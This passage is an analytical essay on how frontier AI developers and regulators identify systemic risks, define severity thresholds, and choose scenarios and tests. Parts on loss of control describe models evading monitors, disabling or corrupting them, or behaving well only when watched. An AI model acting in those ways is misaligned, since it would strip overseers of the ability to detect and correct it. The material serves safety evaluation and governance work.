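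2. It analyses the nature of each risk, for instance how fast the harm would spread and how hard it would be to reverse, along with the risk's sources, such as the model's capabilities and the way people can access it.
3. It decides on that basis which of the risks are systemic.

The signatory must also include four specified risks, whatever the three steps produce:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning that the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making them much easier for malicious actors.
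- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

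A company can therefore add to the four specified risks but cannot drop any of them. The open part of the process could add many more. ALLAI mentions major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples of what belongs on the initial list. In practice, it may add few. OpenAI lists only the four specified systemic risks in its governance framework and does not say there which others it considered and rejected.

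For each of the four specified risks, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, has no identification process of this kind. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and mitigating "catastrophic risk", and the statute defines that term in two parts. The first concerns the size of the harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The second part limits the ways in which the harm can come about. The model must do one of the following:

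- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute also excludes risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is much like the net-new criterion OpenAI and Meta apply.

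The statute does not cover manipulation, except when an unsupervised model commits theft by tricking its victims. Its cyber clause applies only when a model attacks without meaningful supervision, so it does not cover intrusions in which criminals direct the model closely. The EU Code does not limit cyber risk to unsupervised attacks.

### How the definition of severe harm changes the list

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both laws, so its list of risks is wider than the one in the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework covers models above the laws' size thresholds once OpenAI has deployed them externally, and in some cases internal deployments where a model might get around oversight. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal size thresholds, and it also applies to significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally.

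The Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for severity than the governance framework. It refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, while the governance framework includes risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in one incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the governance framework's bar is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. The difference therefore matters most for harms that mainly destroy property, such as cyberattacks. xAI's figures, more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, are close to the legal thresholds.

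OpenAI's version mentions only fatalities, while the California statute also counts serious injuries. An incident that killed ten people and badly injured 60 would meet the statutory figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI introduces its figure with the word "including", so it has not strictly excluded such an incident, but a team that built its scenarios around the figure might exclude it.

Three invented incidents show how much depends on the definition:

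| Incident | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | California's act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model's expert-level help, an attacker releases a chemical that kills 60 people | Below the bar | Covered | Covered |
| Criminals closely direct a model through a sophisticated attack that does $5 billion of damage | Below the bar | Outside the cyber clause | Covered |
| Personalised messages from a model distort a national election, and nobody dies | Below the bar | Not covered | Covered |

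However, the severity figures explain only part of the difference between OpenAI's two lists. Nuclear weapons always met the severity threshold, and the governance framework includes them because both legal texts name them. It includes manipulation because the EU Code names it. Lowering the death threshold would not have been enough to bring manipulation in, since it is hard to attribute 50 deaths in one incident to a campaign of persuasion.

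The lower bar also barely changed OpenAI's capability thresholds, which are much the same for an attack that kills 50 people as for one that kills thousands. In the governance framework, the second of three weapons tiers repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold for biological and chemical risk in almost the same words, and the third tier does the same with the Critical threshold. The upper two cyber tiers also closely follow their counterparts in the Preparedness Framework.

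That may be a mistake, because attackers need less help to carry out smaller attacks. The lowest cyber tier includes a model that gives "material technical assistance" to active operations using known methods, and one of OpenAI's examples is a coordinated campaign affecting several organisations. Such a campaign could plausibly cause $1 billion of losses without the novel or automated hacking that defines the higher tiers. A developer that lowers the level of harm it counts as severe should check whether it also needs to lower its thresholds.

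The law seems to have had more effect on loss of control. In April 2025, OpenAI kept autonomous replication and long-range autonomy as research categories because it considered its threat models for them too immature for tracking. Thirteen months later it published three tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model performs roughly like a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people or systems monitor its written reasoning. At the third, it outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except for self-improvement, but testers can measure models against them, which they could not do with the research categories. The timing suggests that OpenAI could have written provisional tiers earlier, though its understanding of the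 threat may have improved in the meantime.

### Harmful manipulation

Persuasion was one of the four categories that OpenAI tracked from 2023. In that first framework, a model reached the Critical threshold if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI tested for this ability before release. According to the o1 system card, for example, OpenAI compared the model's arguments with replies people had written on a Reddit debating forum, and rated the model "medium" for persuasion.

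In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. It said that these risks did not fit the criteria and that many required solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its work with C2PA, which sets standards for recording where media came from, and to its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. OpenAI said it would handle the remaining risk through its Model Spec (its published rules for model behavior), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. It also committed to keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect people's emotional well-being, but not as a condition of release.

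Others moved in the opposite direction within months. The EU Code included harmful manipulation among its specified risks in July 2025. In September, Google DeepMind added a capability level for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm as the expected result.

OpenAI brought manipulation back as a risk in May 2026, in its governance framework. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three domains (weapons, cyber offence and loss of control), but says it is "still in the early stages" of an approach to manipulation. It describes three tiers for each of the other domains, while for manipulation it mentions a tier that may change substantially but does not describe it.

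This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. In the Code's recitals, signatories recognise that model evaluations are "integral along the entire model lifecycle" and will often require state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. OpenAI does not claim to have ruled manipulation out. However, its public document only summarises the full framework that the Code requires, so OpenAI may have defined tiers that it has not published.

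#### The case for monitoring after release

OpenAI argues that "system level mitigations", which include monitoring a model after its release, work better against influence operations and many other manipulation risks than evaluating the model beforehand. It gives little reasoning in the governance framework, but there is a good case for this view.

A persuasive model does large-scale harm only if it reaches a large audience. Suppose that human canvassers persuade 2 per cent of the people they talk to and a model persuades 6 per cent. If the canvassers talk to 10,000 people and the model talks to a million, the canvassers persuade 200 and the model persuades 60,000, which is 300 times as many. The model's skill accounts for a factor of 3 and its reach for a factor of 100. A test before release measures only the skill, because reach depends on who uses the model and through which accounts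 and channels. A developer can observe that only once people are using it.

Monitoring also suits manipulation as OpenAI defines it, which is mainly influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. These campaigns leave traces, such as many accounts making similar requests, and investigators can shut them down before they reach many people. A laboratory test can't reproduce such a campaign, and its results may mislead, because people who argue with a chatbot for an experiment are not in the same position as voters who see a post in their feed.

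#### The case for testing before release

The Code defines manipulation more broadly than OpenAI does. Its definition includes targeting people who make high-stakes decisions, and it emphasizes influence over many turns of conversation that the person cannot reasonably detect. A model could gradually mislead one minister or bank executive without producing any coordinated pattern for a monitoring team to find. OpenAI defines the risk mainly as campaigns, which makes monitoring look more adequate than it is for the full risk specified in the Code.

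Developers can also monitor only part of how their models are used. OpenAI can inspect requests to its own servers, but it cannot follow a message that a user copies into another service. Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer see most of the model's use. Monitoring can also come too late, since banning the accounts behind a campaign does not reverse an election that has already taken place.

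In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but he denies that this excuses the developer. He points to OpenAI's old Critical threshold, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Watching users would be a poor way to discover that a model had this ability. The developer's own staff would also be exposed before release, because they work with models internally, and some of them decide whether safeguards are good enough. Mowshowitz particularly objects that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a research category. Doing so would have required little of the company, and its reasons for leaving persuasion out of the tracked categories do not explain why it also refused this lighter option.

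*Fortune* (2025) quoted a more neutral view of the change from Shyam Krishna, a research leader in AI policy, who said that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". It also reported praise for other parts of the update, including the stronger emphasis on replication and on models that evade safeguards.

#### What the persuasion experiments add

Experiments published in June 2026 provide evidence on whether the risk is real and whether it can be measured. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

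The donation result is the more informative of the two. Many persuasion studies ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after reading an argument, but people can change their answer without changing what they do. Donating costs them money. The comparison with professionals also matters because it bears on whether AI adds to the harm that human persuaders can already do. A campaign that once needed hundreds of trained canvassers might now need only a subscription and some software.

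Still, persuading someone to give to charity isn't manipulation. The Code addresses strategic distortion, and a model may succeed without deception because it has more facts and patience. The experiments also measure success per conversation, so they can't show how many people would choose to have one with a stranger's chatbot. They weaken the claim that persuasion is too immature a subject to test, but they don't settle whether persuasion can cause harm on the scale defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

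#### Using both

Testing and monitoring provide different information, and a developer can use both. In the worked example, a pre-release test would show whether the factor for skill is 3 or 30, which determines how small a campaign the monitoring team needs to catch. Monitoring would then supply the figure for reach. The AI Office discussed combining the two in this way with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, information about real-world use could complement evaluations before deployment.

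If a developer relies mainly on monitoring, outsiders need some way to judge how well it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an example from another domain, the monitoring of powerful models that use tools during training and evaluation. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity, and it estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Its governance framework contains no comparable figures for manipulation, such as how quickly it detects an influence operation or what share of conversations it examines. Until OpenAI publishes some, its claim that monitoring suits this risk better than testing is difficult to check.

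## Choosing a few scenarios to stand for a whole risk

A developer that has selected cyber offence for focused testing must still choose among thousands of possible attacks that differ in attacker, victim and method. It will write out perhaps three to ten of them, and most of its later conclusions about cyber offence will depend on them.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives little guidance on how many scenarios to write. Under Measure 2.2, signatories develop "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified, and the number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be appropriate. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a signatory could defend three scenarios or thirty if it can show that they serve that purpose. Signatories must then base their risk modelling on these scenarios (Measure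 3.3) and estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words (Measure 3.4), so a poor set of scenarios can distort the estimate for the whole risk.

### What a usable scenario specifies

The example of the small cell had an actor, steps, an outcome and a contribution from the model. Meta also counts the deployment context as part of a scenario, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* adds the other tools an adversary would use alongside the model. With the target, testers need seven things. The table fills them in for one of the nine cyberattacks that *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled as part of a project led by SaferAI.

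| Part | What it tells the testers | Ransomware against a small business |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and skill | How much expertise the model has to supply | Attackers at the middle of five levels, which run from hobbyists to the most capable states |
| Resources | What the attacker can get without the model | Whatever attackers at that level usually have |
| Target | How strong the defences are | A small firm with money and data worth stealing |
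| Steps | Which abilities to measure | Break in through an application exposed to the internet, then lock the firm's data and threaten to publish it |
| Outcome | How much harm is at stake | Economic damage in US dollars per year |
| Model's contribution | What to compare the model with | More attackers, more attempts, a better chance of success or more damage per attack than with negligible use of AI |
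| Deployment | Which version of the model to test, and with which safeguards | Attackers get full use of the model's dangerous capabilities, by defeating its safeguards or modifying a downloadable model |

If the scenario leaves out a part, testers will fill it in themselves, often without noticing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template that developers can adapt, includes a scenario in which an AI system discovers several elite-level exploits and a destructive worm spreads them across critical systems, causing $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The scenario specifies the outcome precisely but not who launches the worm. If a team of experts does, testers should measure how much the model speeds them up. If the model acts alone, they should measure what it can do without help. A model could do well in one of these experiments and badly in the other.

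How the model is deployed is the easiest part of a scenario to forget. Meta expects cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes to come mainly from people misusing models it has released, but thinks loss of control may be about as likely under any kind of deployment, including use only by its own staff. A loss-of-control scenario that begins with a customer's request would therefore miss the months in which only employees use the model.

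Each added detail makes the test easier to design, but it also makes the scenario less likely to happen exactly as described and less representative of others. A sensible rule is to fix the details that would change the test and leave the rest open. Murray and colleagues similarly keep phases such as the initial break-in general when they model attacks by states, because the methods are often unknown or vary widely and further detail would be speculation.

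### Meta's twelve scenarios

Meta has published one of the clearest sets of scenarios. It names eight catastrophic outcomes and gives one or two scenarios for each, without the detailed steps.

| Domain | Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attacks that cause mass casualties or major losses become easier or cheaper | A model substantially helps to compromise an organisation with typical defences, for much less money or time than without frontier AI |
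| Cyber | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more on average |
| Cyber | Mass casualties or major losses through fraud, extortion and scams | Automation greatly expands scams, from choosing victims to moving the money |
| Chemical and biological | Actors of low or moderate skill gain known medium-impact weapons | A small cell succeeds at complex scientific work; a small cell makes an otherwise low-impact attack worse |
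| Chemical and biological | Highly skilled actors gain high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents | A well-resourced group obtains such an agent and scales up production; a well-resourced group upgrades a weaker agent |
| Chemical and biological | Highly skilled actors develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | A group with extensive resources develops a novel agent meaningfully faster |
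| Loss of control | People can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment | New abilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them; behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict behaviour in use |
| Loss of control | People can no longer monitor a model in operation | A model disables or corrupts its monitors; a model evades them by adapting its behaviour |

The published cyber scenarios define the model's contribution by how much cheaper or faster it makes an attack, without specifying an attacker. This suits a domain where many kinds of people could run the same operation. The scenario on software flaws has a usable measure, a month of work by an expert team. The other two use the phrase "significantly less cost and/or time", so testers still have to decide what counts as significant.

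Meta grades its chemical and biological scenarios by the actor's skill and the weapon's impact, but does not cover every combination. No scenario has a highly skilled group making a medium-impact weapon, perhaps because such groups can already do so without AI, in which case the harm is not net new. There is also no scenario in which a low-skilled group makes a high-impact weapon. Meta can reasonably omit it if any model able to help beginners make a high-impact weapon could already help them make a medium-impact one, because tests for the less severe scenario would then detect the danger. Both explanations are inferences, but a developer that grades scenarios in a similar way should record its reason for each combination it omits.

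#### Why loss of control needs a different method

For weapons and cyberattacks, Meta starts from a catastrophe and works back to the paths that lead there. Its loss-of-control scenarios end at a failed safeguard, because Meta cannot foresee every disaster that might follow and many paths to disaster involve the same few control mechanisms. Meta currently focuses on two mechanisms, evaluation before deployment and oversight during operation. Its definition of loss of control is close to the EU Code's, but adds containment and requires that people have no feasible way to regain control.

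The resulting scenarios have no human attacker, no target and no stated amount of damage. One of them does not require a model to misbehave, because a company could build new abilities faster than its staff can assess them. This method lets a single scenario represent every disaster that depends on the same failure, but nobody can rank these scenarios by severity against a biological attack, since they stop before anyone comes to harm.

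METR's template describes scenarios in more detail. In one, a model that does much of an AI company's research sabotages the company and compromises the models the company supplies to businesses and governments. The detail makes the stakes clearer, but a test built closely around this scenario would provide little evidence about other disasters. Meta's approach is better for choosing what to test, as long as the developer keeps looking for paths to harm that involve neither mechanism.

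### Four rules for choosing

Suppose a developer has room for only one of Meta's chemical and biological scenarios. Its choice depends on which rule it follows.

Choosing the most severe scenario means testing whether a model helps a well-resourced group develop a novel biological agent. This focuses effort on the worst harm. However, the most severe scenarios often demand the most from both the model and the attacker, so models may be unable to help with them for years while becoming useful for simpler attacks.

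A developer that prefers the most likely scenario will choose one closer to past attacks. It can then use historical data, and colleagues will find the scenario easy to believe. But harms that only frontier AI makes possible have no historical record, so this rule tends to exclude the risks that safety frameworks are meant to address.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend giving priority to the most severe and probable harms. One way to do this is to multiply probability by severity. Suppose one attack has a 2 per cent chance each year of killing 100 people, and another has a 0.01 per cent chance of killing 100,000. The expected deaths are 2 and 10 a year, so the rarer attack comes first. But if its true probability is a tenth of that estimate, its expected deaths fall to 1 a year and the order reverses. An error of that size is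 entirely possible for unprecedented harms.

Another rule is to choose the scenario that demands the least of the attacker, which leads to the small cell. The argument for this choice is that far more people could attempt such an attack than could run a large weapons programme. But a less skilled attacker needs more help from the model, including explanations that a non-expert can follow, so such a scenario may require a more capable model.

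Under the last rule, the developer chooses scenarios as a set, picking those that together require the widest range of enabling capabilities. This gives the broadest view of what the model can do and doesn't depend on unreliable probability estimates. Used alone, the rule could lead a developer to give one of the few places to an unlikely and fairly mild scenario just because it requires an unusual capability.

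Choosing scenarios well takes more than one rule. A reasonable procedure is to choose the first scenario by severity and likelihood together, then add scenarios that test the most important abilities not yet covered. It is useful to check the attackers' skill levels at the end, because a set with only expert or only beginner attackers has an obvious gap.

### When one scenario can stand for another

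When testing a model's capabilities, the result in one scenario provides evidence about another only if the harder scenario requires everything the easier one does, and more. A model that cannot complete the easier scenario should then be unable to complete the harder one. Failure at the harder scenario is much less informative about the easier one, because the model may lack only the extra ability.

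A made-up example shows how lopsided this is. Suppose that before any testing, experts think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can complete the easier scenario and a 20 per cent chance that it can also complete the harder one.

- If they learn that the model cannot complete the easier scenario, the chance that it can complete the harder one falls from 20 per cent to zero.
- If they learn only that it cannot complete the harder scenario, the chance that it can complete the easier one falls from 50 per cent to (0.5 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 37.5 per cent.

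A capable model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly. If that happens one time in ten and a model fails the easier scenario, the chance that it can complete the harder one is 0.02 ÷ 0.55, or about 4 per cent. That is still a large drop from 20 per cent, so testing easier scenarios is a good use of a developer's limited time.

Meta applies this reasoning to the risk of cyberattacks. It first gives models simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and minimal defences, and moves on to realistic networks only if a model does well enough. As with OpenAI's proxy tests, success on the simple challenges means only that the developer can't use them to rule out the danger.

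"Easier" has to mean easier for the model, with the same abilities involved. Neither of Meta's low-skill and high-skill biological scenarios is easier than the other in this sense. A model might explain things too poorly to help a beginner but still give an expert what the expert lacks. An attacker may also succeed at a scenario that the model failed on its own, if specialised software supplies the ability the model was missing. Testers should therefore give the model the tools that the scenario allows the attacker.

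#### Safeguards reverse the direction

A developer learns more about its safeguards by testing them against the strongest attack. If a system keeps refusing dangerous requests while a skilled team spends weeks trying to get round it, it will probably also stop a beginner who tries the same techniques. If the developer tests only against a beginner, it learns little about whether the system would stop a skilled team.

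Meta assumes competent, motivated adversaries and chooses them based on how it plans to release the model. If the model will run on Meta's servers, it considers people who can send requests and know the best current techniques for getting past refusals. If it plans to publish the model's weights, it also considers people who can retrain the model. The two groups attack in different ways, so a refusal system that blocks every attack through Meta's servers provides almost no evidence about what happens after someone downloads the weights.

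The same caution applies to Meta's two monitoring scenarios, sabotage of monitors and evasion of them. Meta keeps them separate because they require different capabilities and different mitigations. Securing monitoring software against tampering does not show that the software would detect a model that behaves well only when watched.

Weak attackers can also matter if there are many of them. If a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts, whoever makes them, 100,000 beginners who each try once will get through 100 times on average. A skilled team that tries 100 times will get through 0.1 times on average, so a test with only that team would probably miss the problem.

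A developer may therefore need at least two scenarios for the same risk, one easy enough that a model's failure would rule out dangerous capabilities, and one with the strongest attacker the developer's safeguards must withstand. Using a single scenario of middling difficulty for both purposes gives weak evidence about both capabilities and safeguards.

### What happened when nuclear regulators chose scenarios

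Decades earlier, nuclear engineers also could not analyse every possible reactor accident, so they designed plants to withstand a limited set of "design-basis accidents". Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that these were originally called "maximum credible accidents". Designers listed events that could credibly lead to fuel damage and a major release of radiation, and used the list to decide which safety features a plant needed. Examples include loss of outside electrical power, a major rupture of the boundary that holds the reactor's coolant, and the ejection of a control rod. A meteor strike was possible but did not count as credible.

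Engineers judged what was credible largely without calculating probabilities. An official study in 1957 showed the limits of that approach. According to Bartel, it gave alarming figures for the consequences of a worst-case accident but no context for them, because nobody had a method for estimating realistic probabilities. A developer that tests only its most severe scenario would similarly learn how bad the outcome could be, but not how likely it is.

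The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) examined a very large number of paths by which a reactor might release radioactivity and identified the ones that determined the risk. The work took 60 people three years, or 70 person-years in total. The study found two broad ways the fuel might melt. In one, the reactor loses its coolant and the emergency cooling system fails. In the other, a disturbance requires the reactor to shut down, and either the shutdown or the removal of the remaining heat fails.

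The study's most important finding for scenario selection was that smaller accidents would contribute significantly to the risk of a meltdown. According to a history by the NRC, the study found this for small losses of coolant, such as those from a small break in a pipe, and for mistakes by operators. In 1979 both occurred at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the accident destroyed a reactor. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* also credits the 1975 study with identifying key safety weaknesses that led to the accident.

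The reasoning about safeguards described above works only if the smaller event is a weaker version of the larger one. A small leak at a plant may not be a weaker version of a major rupture once operators' mistakes play a part, so a plant able to survive the rupture might not survive the leak. A developer might be similarly wrong to assume that protections against a spectacular attack by a state would also handle ordinary criminals or its own staff's mistakes.

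A review panel praised the nuclear study's method but called some of its calculations "indefensible". In a statement reproduced in the University of Victoria's *Reports Summary Wash 1400*, the NRC accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute risk values uncritically in regulation or public policy. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The study had been right about which kinds of accident deserved attention, even though its probabilities were unreliable, so its ranking is more useful than its probabilities to a developer choosing scenarios.

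AI developers also have to plan for attackers who adapt, a problem that reactor engineers mostly did not have. The Frontier Model Forum points out that nuclear risk estimates can draw on records of how often components fail, while estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative and more often concern deliberate misuse. An attacker who finds one route blocked may well try another, so protecting against only the selected scenarios can make the others more likely.

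### Putting numbers on cyber scenarios

Murray and colleagues apply the nuclear idea to cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes a method for mapping every possible risk scenario for a model. In practice, the project had to narrow these to nine.

The researchers first described each attack by its actor, its target and its "vector", the sequence of events that leads to harm. They left out the strength of the defences, which follows from the target, and the attacker's intent, which follows from the actor and the vector. They took five levels of actor from an existing classification and sorted the US and British lists of critical sectors into four groups of targets. For vectors, they started with seven types of attack found in real incidents, such as phishing and malware, then worked with cybersecurity experts to describe complete attacks.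 The original seven types alone would give 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 combinations.

They reduced the combinations by four principles:

- They favoured attacks that historical data showed to be common.
- They removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.
- They kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.
- They removed near-duplicates.

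The nine remaining scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Four of them form two pairs. The scenarios in each pair have the same attacker and method, but one has a small target and the other a large one. This is a good use of similar scenarios, because comparing their results tests whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger and better-defended victims.

The principles also have drawbacks. Favouring common attacks gives the researchers data to work with, but it conflicts with the aim of finding net-new harms. Six of the nine scenarios involve financially attractive targets, and none involves the group containing transport and emergency services. The researchers also measure all harm in dollars, so a scenario that mainly causes loss of life may look less important than it is.

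For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. In outline, they multiply the four to get the expected annual damage. Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI lets each attacker make 15 attempts and raises the success rate to 6 per cent, the expected damage rises to $90 million. A developer that tested each ability separately and asked only whether any result was alarming might miss this 80 per cent increase, because each of the two changes looks modest.

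The researchers collected estimates of these factors for different levels of AI performance on two sets of hacking tasks. Nine human experts made estimates for one scenario, and language models prompted to act as experts made them on a larger scale. The models' estimates were close to the humans' for probabilities but often lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. For seven of the nine scenarios, the results suggested that the best AI systems at the time raised the risk above the baseline. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, in these results. If that is right, a developer that chooses scenarios only because they demand little of the attacker will miss much of the risk.

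Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Neither set of tasks directly measures social engineering, for example, although several of the attacks depend on it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another companion paper, acknowledges precise quantification is not always feasible and describes a middle way, in which analysts assign numbers to qualitative judgements. Published estimates are still useful because critics can see which factor they disagree with, whereas two experts who both call a risk "high" may mean very different things.

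### Five scenarios and room for two

Suppose a developer has used a model of this kind to divide the estimated risk in one domain among five scenarios. The letters stand for six enabling capabilities, and an AI model needs every capability listed for a scenario to complete it.

| Scenario | Share of estimated risk | Capabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 30% | A, B, C |
| S2 | 25% | C, D |
| S3 | 10% | D, E, F |
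| S4 | 20% | A, E |
| S5 | 15% | B, F |

The developer can test only two scenarios in depth. If it picks the two largest, S1 and S2, it covers 55 per cent of the risk directly but only four of the six capabilities, because both scenarios require capability C. If it picks S1 and S3, it covers only 40 per cent of the risk directly, but the tests involve all six capabilities. No other pair covers more than four capabilities.

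Which pair is better depends on how the developer tests. If it measures each capability separately, S1 and S3 are better. The results might show that a model has A but lacks E, and the developer could then conclude, without running S4, that the model cannot complete it. With S1 and S2, the developer would learn nothing about E or F, and the three scenarios that need them carry 45 per cent of the risk.

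That advantage disappears if the developer records only whether the model completes each scenario from start to finish. A model that lacks only B and F fails both S1 and S3 but can complete S2 and S4, which carry 45 per cent of the risk. A model that lacks only C fails both S1 and S2 but can complete the other three, which also carry 45 per cent. In the worst case, a model that fails both tested scenarios can still complete scenarios carrying the same share of the risk, whichever pair the developer chose, and S1 and S2 directly cover more of the total risk.

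The estimated shares are uncertain too. The case for S1 and S2 rests on a lead of 15 percentage points, and few current estimates of AI risk are accurate enough for that lead to be reliable. The capability lists may also be wrong, but experts can check them one step at a time. A developer that can measure capabilities separately should therefore start with S1 and S3, and add S2 if it has room for a third scenario. The three together would cover 65 per cent of the risk directly and still include all six capabilities.

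While models are weak, the developer may not need to measure all six capabilities. Every scenario requires at least one of C, E and F, so a model that lacks all three cannot complete any scenario. The "tripwires" in OpenAI's first framework follow the same logic. Measuring only two capabilities would not be enough, because no two of S2, S4 and S5 share a capability. Once a model acquires C, E or F, the developer has to measure the other capabilities in the scenarios that require it. Only a test of the full scenario can show whether a model with all the required capabilities can combine them.

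## Turning scenarios into tests during training and before release

Nobody can safely act out an entire biological attack, so developers measure parts of the scenario and infer the rest. Meta's scenario about a small cell of low-skilled attackers is a useful example of how a written description becomes a set of scores.

### One scenario from start to finish

OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Starting from those headings, a developer would do roughly the following:

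1. Biologists describe what the cell has to achieve at each stage and how far it would get with textbooks and search engines alone.
2. They identify the help the cell would need from a model. OpenAI's tests cover information, such as how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and also action, such as ordering materials over the internet.
3. The developer builds proxy tests for each kind of help, for example expert-written questions that software can mark.
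4. Before running the tests, the developer fixes a score that will count as a warning. OpenAI calls this an "indicative threshold".
5. The developer runs the tests and sends the results to whoever decides. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has or has not reached a capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or probing by experts.

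Setting the warning score before testing makes it harder for people with a launch date to dismiss a worrying result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes expert performance as a natural reference point. If a beginner with a model still does much worse than an expert, the beginner has probably not overcome the obstacle. The warning score should be somewhat lower than the expert score, because people often find better ways to prompt a model after its release. Suppose experts answer 60 per cent of the troubleshooting questions correctly, and the developer thinks better prompting could add 10 points to the model's score. The developer would then set the warning at 50 per cent, and a model that scored 52 would get a deeper study even though it was still behind the experts.

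The developer should also look at the five stages separately. A model that scores 90 per cent on four stages and 20 per cent on the fifth averages 76 per cent, which hides the most useful result, its weakness on the fifth stage. That weakness is reassuring only if the cell cannot get help with that stage elsewhere, which the biologists should judge.

A model that refuses to answer can score low even if it is able to do the task. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses. It runs this version at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task.

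### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment, which differ greatly in cost and in how much they can establish.

| Assessment | What testers do | Time and cost | What a reassuring result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's scores with those of a model already judged acceptable | Days, mostly automated | The new model adds no more risk than the old one | Benchmarks relate only indirectly to harm |
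| Bottleneck | Test a specific ability that experts think attackers lack | A few days to a couple of weeks near a threshold, longer if the findings need follow-up | The obstacle would remain even if many people had the model | Experts may have picked the wrong obstacle |
| Threat simulation | Run a large part of the scenario, often with and without the model | Extremely resource-intensive, and perhaps not feasible for every model | The model adds little under realistic conditions | Safe substitutes for dangerous steps, and often too few participants |

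In a relative assessment for the small cell, a new model might score lower on every biology benchmark than one the developer has already released. This is good evidence if the judgement about the older model was right, but it is weaker if the new model has gained a different kind of ability. For example, a model that can follow laboratory work through a camera might help the cell more than the older model, even with lower benchmark scores.

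A bottleneck assessment can rule out the scenario by finding one necessary ability that the model lacks and the cell cannot get elsewhere. The Forum points out that attackers might combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical details, to get past obstacles that would stop them with either model alone. Developers usually test each model by itself, so they would miss this.

The main advantage of threat simulations is that they do not require testers to have identified the right bottleneck. However, they can overstate or understate the risk. The organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which real attackers would have to find for themselves, so participants may get further than attackers would. With few participants, a real effect can also be too small to distinguish from statistical noise.

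The Forum outlines a sequence in which developers use relative assessments for models well below the frontier, bottleneck assessments for models that relative assessments cannot clear, and simulations when no bottleneck remains. It also suggests running simulations periodically instead of before each release, to learn what current models in general can do. This is sensible for long studies, but the results apply to a new model only if it resembles the models studied.

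### When to test

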